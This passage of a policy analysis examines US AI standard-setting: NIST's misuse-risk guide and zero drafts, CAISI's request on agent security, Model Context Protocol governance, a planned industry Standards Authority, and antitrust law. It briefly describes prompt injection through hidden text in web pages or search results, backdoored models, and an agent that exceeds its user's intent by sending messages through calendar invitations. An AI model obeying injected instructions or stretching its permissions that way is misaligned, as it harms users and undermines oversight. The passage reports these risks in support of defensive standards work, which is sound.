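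The commenters were also more closely connected than the table shows. Meta helped found the AI Alliance and belonged to the Forum, so the agreement between the two groups may partly reflect Meta's view. The AI Alliance quoted the Forum's advice on marginal risk and asked NIST to build on the Forum's best practices for testing. Schuett had once worked on Google DeepMind's public policy team. The Oxford comment was still not a company's comment, and some of the requests in it, such as safety cases, would have made more work for developers.

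Most of the comments came from groups that would like to be seen as influential. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) identifies several changes that matched the organisation's earlier feedback. The AI Alliance also saw changes that matched its own. Both organisations may have influenced the draft, but NIST did not publish a list showing which comment led to which change.

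The evidence is weakest on who prompted the changes concerning outside red teams and independent recipients of information. These changes probably mattered most to companies wanting to limit outside scrutiny, yet the Forum's comment asked for neither. A few months later, Microsoft asked the European Commission to make outside evaluation optional, so at least one developer favored that. But a commenter with no link to industry could also have argued for the changes on the grounds that independent experts in biological weapons are scarce, as the institute had noted in the first draft. Some of the more than 70 commenters may have asked for these changes, or a company may have raised them privately.

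This case is some evidence that NIST does not simply copy what frontier developers want. Researchers at a non-profit obtained several specific changes, and NIST did not act on part of the Forum's short list. It is not evidence that developers had little influence, because they also reach NIST in ways other than public comments. NIST could make their influence easier to judge by publishing its reply to each comment with the next draft, as some standards committees do for their members.

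### A guide that NIST has not finished

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out, but NIST kept the consultation open until 15 March. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, was among the respondents. The Forum lists no comment on the second draft, although it sent the government its views on a national AI action plan the day before the consultation closed.

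NIST does not appear to have published a final version of the guide, but it has not announced that it has abandoned it either. In March 2026, a year after the comment period ended, its website still presented the second draft as the current text. In an update that month to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) described the project as active, but only as of August 2025.

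Developers can still use the draft, and its advice on threat profiles and testing is just as useful unfinished. But despite the effort that went into the comments, nobody has formally adopted it so far. A draft carries less weight in a contract or a lawsuit than a final text does, and a company criticised for ignoring it can reply that NIST never settled on the wording. The delay has also held up guidance on subjects that were meant to come later. Neither draft covers accidental harm, for example. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) pointed to the need for future guidance on accidents and on AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended.

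NIST has also continued to write other guidance. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that the agency was preparing a cybersecurity profile for AI and that CAISI was helping with related guidance on securing different kinds of AI systems. CAISI has also asked for advice on the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

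### Zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to bring public comment into the making of formal standards. According to ANSI (2025), NIST first publishes a concept paper or outline and collects comments. Its staff then write a "zero draft", an early but fairly complete text, revise it after further rounds of comment, and submit it to a standards body as a proposal for a formal standard.

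NIST proposed four topics and chose two after hearing from interested groups. One is how to document AI models and datasets for the public. The other is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that an AI system works as intended and meets its requirements. NIST adjusted the topics to avoid overlapping with standards that other bodies were already writing. In a 2026 presentation, NIST said the documents on both topics were still in production.

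The project could matter more than an ordinary consultation because much of a standard's first working draft tends to remain in the final version. NIST intends to hand over its drafts at an advanced stage, so a person who persuades NIST to include a clause may not have to make the whole case again in committee.

NIST's outline for the testing standard also describes a general framework that leaves each organisation to define its own requirements and objectives, and does not focus on particular testing methods. That suits a standard that has to cover both a bank's fraud detector and a frontier model. But a company could follow it carefully and still choose a test that its model was sure to pass. Anyone who wants a fixed minimum would have to get it into a later standard.

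### Who benefits from an open draft

NIST says it wants to broaden participation and speed up the work. It invited comments on the testing outline until 12 September 2025, and at least two industry groups commented that day. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) offered its members' technical expertise and the consensus it had developed through its technical reports. The US Chamber of Commerce's *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025) praised the process as inclusive and as a way to produce voluntary standards "grounded in industry expertise".

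The Forum's comment shows another way for a private text to move towards a formal standard. The Forum offers its reports to NIST as a consensus, and NIST may pass some of the material on to a standards body. Others can object before NIST finishes its draft, but a small charity would have to start from scratch, while the Forum submits text that its members' specialists have already discussed.

The comments on NIST's earlier drafts are the best evidence of who responds to this kind of consultation. They suggest that a lack of time or money is a much smaller obstacle than at JTC 21 or ISO, since a state attorney general or a private citizen can write one letter instead of spending three years on a committee. Schuett and colleagues sent more than twenty pages on AI 800-1, including suggestions for individual sentences, while the Forum sent five.

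Most of the known comments on AI 800-1 came from organisations that follow AI policy professionally. These include think tanks and advocacy groups that criticise the industry, so the process reaches beyond companies. But there is little sign that the people whom misuse would harm commented, or that groups such as hospitals and local police, which would have to deal with the consequences, did. They may not know that a consultation is open, because they are unlikely to see a notice in the Federal Register.

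Zero drafts therefore seem to widen participation, mainly among groups already organised. They are still an improvement on a first draft that one company's engineer writes for a closed working group. NIST could involve more groups by asking particular ones for their views and paying those that cannot spare the time.

The advantage may also fade once NIST hands over the text. A standards body can rewrite a zero draft under its own rules, and writing to NIST gives a group no right to a seat or a vote there. Microsoft and Google already have people on the American committee that deals with international AI standards. A housing charity that persuaded NIST to add a clause would have to join that committee to defend it, or hope that NIST, which is also a member, will defend it.

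## Standards for AI agents

NIST has also begun working on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools such as an email account, a web browser or a company database. In early 2026, CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, asked the public how to make agents secure. By then, many agents connected to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a public specification that Anthropic released in late 2024.

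### What CAISI asked

CAISI published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January and accepted responses until 9 March. The request covered agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, for example by sending a payment or deleting a file. It did not cover ordinary chatbots or the use of agents to attack other people's computers.

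CAISI was concerned that an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads, or build a secret weakness into the agent's model. It was also concerned that an agent nobody had tampered with might pursue its task in a harmful way. Its questions covered the threats particular to agents, the available defences, ways to assess an agent's security, and ways to limit, monitor and undo an agent's actions. CAISI also asked where research and government help would matter most.

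CAISI promised to post every relevant comment online, unedited, and marked nine questions as priorities for people with little time. But it addressed its request for comments mainly to developers, companies that use agents, and security researchers. Few other people could say how well a defence works in practice.

### Who answered and what they wanted

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments. Software companies such as ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta responded, as did trade associations for telecoms, software and consumer technology. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Bank Policy Institute also responded. The think tanks and campaign groups that commented included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for a New American Security, for which Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) wrote *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*.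 The respondents named here include a wide range of businesses and some outside critics, but this list does not show what share of the comments came from each sector.

The trade associations wanted voluntary guidance that did not prescribe particular methods, according to the web version of the Technology Policy Institute's roundup *Securing AI Agent Systems*. ACT, a trade association for app developers, added that guidance written for companies with enormous computing resources would shut out small ones. Several software companies favoured human approval for important actions. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without anyone checking.

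The Frontier Model Forum answered on the last day. The Frontier Model Forum's *Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) names four concerns: agents that take harmful actions, agents that leak private data, corrupted models, and unsafe settings. It describes "prompt injection", in which hidden instructions take over an agent, as an unsolved weakness. The Forum recommended research and guidance in five areas:

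- how to give agents access to tools and limit their privileges
- how several agents should interact
- how to resist prompt injection
- how to make agents reliable enough for high-stakes work
- how to evaluate agents.

These are sensible priorities, and the Frontier Model Forum was candid about prompt injection. But it did not propose any minimum requirements that a developer should meet before releasing an agent. In June it published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which calls security a shared responsibility of developers, the businesses that deploy agents, and users, but leaves open who should pay when an agent does damage.

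Anthropic (2026) sent a much longer answer and identified a gap in NIST's existing guidance. The guidance covers outsiders who attack an AI system and people who misuse one, but not an agent that does harm while working normally. For example, an agent without access to email might find that it can send a message by editing a calendar invitation. It has used only the permissions its user gave it, but the user never meant to allow this. Anthropic also pointed out that NIST had mentioned misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour in its 2024 draft profile on generative AI but dropped them from the final version, and asked for this risk to go back into the guidance.

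Anthropic wanted NIST to define such failures and develop ways to measure them, but it opposed mandatory designs. It argued that a rule requiring users to approve every action could fail because people get used to clicking "yes". In its data on a coding agent, experienced users let the agent act without individual approval about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted it more. This evidence is useful, and a consumer group could not have collected it, but Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if the rules leave it free to choose the design.

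Companies wanted different things. Anthropic thought agents should identify themselves to websites, but warned that firms standing between the two, which it did not name, could use this identification to block agents or charge them. Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, asked for cryptographic proof of what an agent has permission to do.

### What CAISI has done since

In May 2026 CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reported wide agreement among commenters that agents create new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to give practical guidance, help people share information and promote standards.

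CAISI had launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative by 18 February, almost three weeks before the deadline for comments. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its aims as supporting industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, encouraging open-source protocols, and advancing research on agents' security and identity. NIST's page *AI Agent Standards Initiative* adds the goal of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The March comments therefore cannot explain the preference for industry-led standards, though companies may have argued for it earlier.

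NIST also invited comments until 2 April on a paper about agent identity and announced listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, including in finance. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early because they might shape the standards before the standards influence government purchasing and bank supervision.

### What the Model Context Protocol does

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for messages between an AI application and the tools it uses. Without a common format, a developer might have to write a separate connection for every pair of application and tool.

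The release notes for the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), use the example of a search for otters. Suppose a user asks an assistant about the animals. The assistant's application requests a list of tools from a server, which is a program that offers them, and the list includes a tool called "search". The model selects it, and the application sends the server a short message with the tool's name and the word "otters". The server runs the search and returns the results, which the application passes to the model. The application could use the same kind of message to book a flight or delete a file.

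The last step is also a weak point, because someone could hide instructions in a search result and the model might follow them. MCP does not solve this. For example, it lets a tool's description include a warning that the tool destroys data, but whether the agent stops to ask for permission depends on its developer. CAISI's work on testing agents would still be needed if every company followed MCP perfectly.

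MCP has influence because so many people already use it, though no law requires them to. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. A small toolmaker can ignore a rule it dislikes, but may then lose access to many of the agents its customers use.

### Who decides

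On 9 December 2025 the MCP project announced that the protocol was moving to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* lists all eight as "platinum" members.

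The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board decides how to spend money, which members to recruit and which new projects to accept. Employees of Google, AWS and OpenAI sit on the board, according to the foundation's *Governing Board*. The board does not decide what goes into MCP, so a company that pays for membership can gain a say in the foundation's budget but not a vote on the specification.

A small group of engineers decides on changes to the Model Context Protocol. Under its governance rules, maintainers look after particular parts of the project, and core maintainers meet every two weeks and vote on proposals. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint and remove core maintainers. The rules call this role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a joking title common in open-source software.

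In April 2026, both lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, worked for Anthropic. They belong to a core group of eight. Clare Liguori of AWS was appointed to the group that month, when Delimarsky was promoted to lead maintainer. Model Context Protocol (2026) cites her experience of running agents for large numbers of developers as the reason for her appointment. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) identifies Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft and Nick Cooper of OpenAI as two more members. At least five of the eight therefore came from large AI or cloud companies. Cooper is also on the foundation's board.

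Anthropic told CAISI that giving MCP to the Linux Foundation had provided neutral governance, which is only partly true. The foundation controls the project's legal home and must approve changes to its governance rules, so Anthropic can no longer simply take MCP back. But the maintainers stayed in place, and two people whom Anthropic pays still have the final say on technical questions. They cannot rewrite the governance rules alone, since an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers (six of the eight). However, only a lead maintainer can propose one.

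The licence is probably a stronger check. It lets anyone copy the specification, change it and publish a rival version. Microsoft or Google could credibly threaten to do so if Anthropic's employees abused their veto. A charity could publish a rival version too, but hardly anyone would use it.

### Who can propose a change

In July 2025, Soria Parra and the other maintainers introduced formal proposals, which Model Context Protocol (2025) described as a way for anyone to suggest changes. A person could start by posting an issue on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its documents.

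The Model Context Protocol's rules for proposals are now stricter. Under its *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal normally needs the support of a working group before the core maintainers will review it. An author who does not belong to the project's GitHub organisation must ask a sponsor or a leader of the group to submit the proposal. A proposal also needs a working prototype before the core maintainers can accept it. The maintainers close a proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor, though its author can revive it by finding one.

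There are practical reasons to require a prototype. The number of proposals has grown, and a prototype can expose a mistake that nobody would notice in a document. But the requirement is hardest on groups without engineers. A privacy organisation can join a working group's online discussion and comment on a draft for free. To get its own idea adopted, it has to persuade people who build agents and then find somebody to write the code.

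Becoming a decision-maker takes even longer. Under the Model Context Protocol's promotion rules, people are expected to spend at least six months as members before becoming maintainers, and normally another six before joining the core group, although the lead maintainers can appoint people directly. As at JTC 21, people can find that much time most easily if their employer pays for it.

### A security fix, from proposal to adoption

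The July 2026 version of MCP includes a defence against "mix-up" attacks. Lauber's *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* explains them with the example of a user who asks a home assistant to feed the pets. To use the pet service, the assistant's application needs permission from a login server. An attacker has added a false server to the choices, and the user picks it by mistake. The false server redirects the user to the real one, where the user sees a familiar page and approves the request. The real server then sends the application a code that it can exchange for access. But the application has the false server on record, so it sends the code there, and the attacker can use it to get into the user's account.

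To fix this, each login server includes its own address in its reply. The application compares this address with that of the server it chose and stops if they differ.

Engineers had known about the attack since 2016, and an internet standard already described the remedy. In December 2025 Kaixuan Luo, who had researched such attacks, wrote to a public mailing list in support of making the remedy mandatory for MCP. Bartlett quoted the message in a reply, *OAuth 2.1*. Emily Lauber, a senior product manager at Microsoft, led an MCP working group on the problem and presented a draft publicly.

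The formal proposal, *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026), dates from 25 March 2026. Paul Carleton, a core maintainer, sponsored it. Lauber recorded which alternatives the group had rejected and why. For example, the group rejected giving the application a different return address for each login server because this did not work with MCP's preferred method for registering applications. She also thanked seven reviewers by name, including Delimarsky.

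The maintainers included the change in a release candidate on 21 May and published the final specification on 28 July, four months after the proposal.

The adopted rule is weaker than the one Luo supported. Applications must check the address if they receive it, but login servers are only advised to send it. If the real server leaves it out, the attack can still succeed. Lauber's reason was that some login servers do not send the address yet, and the proposal allows for a stricter rule later. Outsiders can see how this compromise came about, and the project's list of changes, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives the numbers of the proposals behind each change.

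Nobody outside JTC 21 can trace a clause this way. However, the example does not show how the maintainers would treat a proposal that was good for the public but expensive for their employers, because every company involved gains when attackers cannot steal its customers' access.

### Who contributes, and the answer to the charge of capture

The maintainers had accepted 44 proposals by October 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol index. Nobody seems to have published a count of the authors' employers, but a researcher could make one because the proposals name their authors. The researcher could then check whether the core maintainers favor their colleagues' proposals.

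Public-interest groups have offered little detailed criticism of MCP's governance, but Soria Parra anticipated the charge of capture when drawing up the rules. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025) proposes giving seats to individuals instead of companies, which is meant to put the protocol's integrity ahead of corporate interests and "prevent capture by any single organization".

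The rule prevents a company from demanding a seat or replacing an engineer who votes against its wishes, and it lets maintainers keep their places when they change jobs. But it does not limit how many maintainers one company may employ, and an engineer who disagrees with an employer about something important still depends on that employer for a salary. A limit on the number of core maintainers from one company, or a rule that the two leads must have different employers, would limit a company's influence more directly.

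Public-interest groups have some access to the wider foundation. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* says that the institute belongs to an industry working group on agent governance there, and that many of the concerns it raised with CAISI had support in that group and in a similar one at the World Economic Forum. As a member, the institute can give its views on how companies should control agents, but it cannot vote on MCP.

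In its answer to CAISI, Anthropic asked NIST to recognise that organisations such as the Agentic AI Foundation can produce credible standards faster than traditional standards bodies. It also suggested that CAISI take observer or advisory roles in these organisations, and argued that they help keep important standards under American stewardship. Anthropic helped found the Agentic AI Foundation, so it had an interest in the recommendation, but MCP's record supports its point about speed.

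The recognition such a body deserves should depend on what it is deciding. Engineers from a few companies can reasonably choose the format of a message, and anyone who finds a flaw can point it out. It is less reasonable for them to decide when an agent must ask before spending someone's money, because the people who would bear the loss have no vote in the core group. A CAISI observer could raise those people's interests, but the lead maintainers would still make the final decision.

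## The companies' plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety standards for the most capable AI models. They would run it separately from NIST and from the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three belong. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and there was no public sign of a launch by early December.

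OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a standards body. Anonymous sources reported the name, the launch date and the decision to go ahead without the government.

### From a July proposal to a private plan

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026, he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away. He proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

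Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, a developer would have to go through it to release a model in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

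Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, based on FINRA. The companies wanted federal oversight at that stage. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to anonymous sources whose account is summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

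Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI. On 12 September he published another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower AI development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported a slowdown. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites people familiar with the matter who said the three companies had been discussing a standards body before the essay appeared.

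On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the plan, which it said originated with Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 21 September OpenAI called for international technical standards under American leadership, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards.

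On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies would proceed without government oversight. This change matters because the body Hassabis proposed could eventually have kept a model off the American market, which a private body cannot do unless a law gives it that power.

The White House then produced its own document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It has four points and emphasises independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that President Trump published it as an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative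 Solution*, sees the voluntary document as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

Six companies have now committed to independent audits, and someone has to decide who is qualified to carry them out. The planned authority may take on that role, but there is no evidence that the White House has chosen it to do so.

### What the authority would do

The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. A testing standard might specify which biology questions to ask a model, how many attempts the testers get, and whether they switch off its safeguards. An incident standard might specify how soon and to whom a developer must report an AI agent that has broken into somebody else's computer. The rules for auditors might stop a firm from auditing a developer in which it owns shares.

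The authority would also need a threshold for calling a model "frontier", because that decides which developers the other standards cover.

Several basic questions are still open:

- **Membership.** The three planners have not said who else may join, or whether outsiders will have seats or votes.
- **Enforcement.** Nobody has set out what happens to a company that breaks a standard.
- **Testing.** Hassabis wanted a body that tests models itself. The reported functions would also suit a small office that only writes instructions for others.
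- **CAISI.** The authority's work could duplicate or contradict CAISI's.

CAISI's position may be changing. In October the British government's AI Security Institute referred to a partner called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). This looks like a new name for CAISI. The British institute is also working with developers on best practice that could later feed into formal standards, and says it does not want to impose requirements. The companies' authority would therefore have at least one public competitor for the same work.

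A body that tests models needs access to them before release, and at present each developer grants access when it chooses, under a confidentiality agreement. The body also needs staff who could earn more at the companies they would be checking. The Council on Foreign Relations raises a security problem that FINRA has never had. A body that held unreleased models from every leading developer would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets.

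### How FINRA works, and what the plan lacks

FINRA is a private, non-profit company, but federal law gives it powers over brokers and puts it under SEC oversight, so it does not depend on its members' goodwill.

| Feature | FINRA | The planned authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Registered with the SEC under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that trade securities for the public | No law requires a developer to join |
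| New rules | FINRA files them with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and must approve most of them | No government approval |
| Board | Public governors must outnumber industry ones | Not announced |
| Investigations | Members must hand over documents and testify | Not announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Not announced |
| Appeals | To a FINRA panel, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not announced |
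| Funding | Industry | Hassabis expected most of it to come from industry |

The new authority would have less power over AI developers than FINRA has over brokers. If a broker hides losses from its customers, FINRA can demand the records, fine the firm and suspend the people responsible. The firm can appeal, but it cannot escape by resigning its membership, because it would lose the right to do business with the public. If an AI developer skipped a biology test that the new authority's standard requires, the authority could only criticise or expel the developer, which could continue selling the model.

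The companies could make up some of the difference by contract, agreeing to pay penalties, let the authority publish its findings, and accept an outside arbitrator's decision. Large customers and insurers could insist on compliance. The authority's texts could gain some legal force through California's SB 53, as the Forum's reports can. None of this would affect a developer that refused to join and had no customers who insisted on compliance.

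The SEC's role also protects the firms that FINRA regulates. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A firm facing expulsion could thus have its case heard by someone other than its competitors. A voluntary AI body would have much less power to put a firm out of business, but a small developer that lost its certificate, and then its customers, would want a similar right to outside review.

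Even with these safeguards, FINRA is an imperfect model. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public board members acquire conflicts of interest and gradually stop representing the public. It therefore matters who appoints the public members and where they work next, as well as how many there are.

### The objections and the replies

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, objected to the plan on 13 September, accusing the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere's record supports his account of the dispute, because the company signed every chapter of the EU code of practice, which independent experts wrote.

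A safety standard can hurt a small company even if nobody intends it to. If testing each new model cost $5 million, that would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but 5% for one with revenue of $100 million. A 30-day wait before release may cost the smaller developer even more. Small companies can also build dangerous models, so instead of exempting them, which is the usual proposal, it might be better to charge fees according to revenue and apply the same tests to models with similar capabilities.

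Developers of open models would have a different problem. Once a company publishes a model for download, it cannot watch for misuse or block a customer, as it could if it ran the model only on its own servers. If the three planners, which sell access to their best models, wrote a standard that required monitoring after release, no open model could meet it. There is a real safety argument for such a requirement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that users can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals, and that outside filters do not constrain it. A fair standard would ask each kind of developer to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, without prescribing a safeguard that only one kind can use. Such a standard would be unlikely unless open-model developers helped write it.

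Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects much of the case for such a body. On 14 September he called the warnings about AI irresponsible and said that the prospect of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science". Nvidia sells chips to the companies that might slow down, so it has a commercial interest in whether they do, as they do themselves. Nvidia still signed the White House commitment two weeks later.

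Meta signed too, which suggests it can accept some form of independent audit. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum but is not one of the three companies behind the new plan. Meta refused to sign the EU code, so it probably would not welcome detailed rules, especially ones drafted by three competitors.

Other critics think no group of companies should police itself. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials are making the decisions in private, without political accountability. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation.

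The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It recommends that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This seems workable, because writing a specification costs far less than running large tests. It would also address part of Hassabis's argument for industry funding, that a testing body needs expensive computing power and first-rate staff.

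The main reply to these critics is that they compare the plan with a federal regulator that nobody was about to create. The president had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and his administration had not agreed on the draft order. Some people also distrust a regulator under any president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls, and notes that AI companies already have internal safety systems.

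Gadinis's argument supports an independent body, but it is not yet clear that the companies are planning one. A private authority could still be better than none if it published its drafts and gave outsiders votes, but worse if legislators took its existence as a reason not to act.

### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree on a standard also agree, to some extent, on how they will compete. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

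The planned authority's functions carry different antitrust risks. Three companies can publish a method for testing models and each still sell what it likes, but an agreement to hold back any model that fails the test would limit what customers can buy. Just Security warns that such an agreement could look like a restriction on output, which may be illegal in itself. It adds that even under the rule of reason, courts have not been very receptive to public safety arguments.

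Fear of the law already affects what companies discuss. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, cheaply copying some of its abilities. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The Frontier Model Forum's director told Congress that its members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made it less clear what is allowed by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months.

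The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 limits the damages that a standards body may have to pay, provided that it notifies the authorities. To qualify, the body must be open, balance the interests involved, allow appeals and work by consensus. A closed authority run by three companies would have trouble qualifying. Even if it did, the protection would not cover the companies themselves, so their lawyers would still have reason to worry about liability.

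By giving up federal oversight, the companies may also have lost a legal defence against antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone connections to two outside brokers without giving the brokers a hearing. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's action. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange fix commission rates because the SEC actively supervised them. An AI authority with no federal supervisor would be closer to the exchange in *Silver*.

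Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (21 September 2026) reported a new case accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The accusation does not show that they agreed on anything. But favorable guidance from the Justice Department would not have prevented the case, because a private plaintiff can sue whatever the government thinks.

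### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

In July 2026 two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, proposed an exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and help one another with certain AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks.

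The bill lists six categories of risk:

- theft, copying or dangerous use of AI by certain foreign adversaries
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of these dangers
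- weak protection against unauthorised access.

Discrimination, privacy and fraud are not on the list, so an authority that wrote standards on those subjects would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

Suppose three developers discover that their next models could help an amateur make a toxin, and agree to wait 60 days while they build better filters. Under the bill, they would first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the delay. They could begin the delay as soon as they sent the notice, because the bill requires neither the department's approval nor a waiting period.

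If a customer or competitor then sued, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows other purposes to make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did. An email in which one executive welcomed the chance to catch up with a fourth developer could therefore badly damage their defense. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop the delay, either because the developers had failed to prove their case or because the delay was likely to increase the risks overall.

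These are serious limits, but the bill's text is looser than its sponsors' summaries suggest. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal. The bill's matching clause refers only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to delay or limit AI, which are more likely to affect the market. A court would probably find that companies fixing prices were not acting exclusively for security, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by extending the clause to such agreements.

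The secrecy provision matters more to outsiders. The Justice Department would have to withhold every notice from the public, so Cohere or a consumer group might never learn that an agreement existed. Secrecy makes sense while a notice describes a weakness that attackers could use, but there is less reason for it a year later, when the companies have fixed the problem. The bill does not require the department to publish even a count of the notices.

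The bill does not mention standards bodies, though Google seems to have them in mind. John Connell, a Google vice president, says in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) that the bill would help companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks as well as on threats. A shared test for biological risks would fit the bill's text fairly easily. A rule that members may hire only auditors certified by the authority would be harder to defend, because it also restricts competition between auditors.

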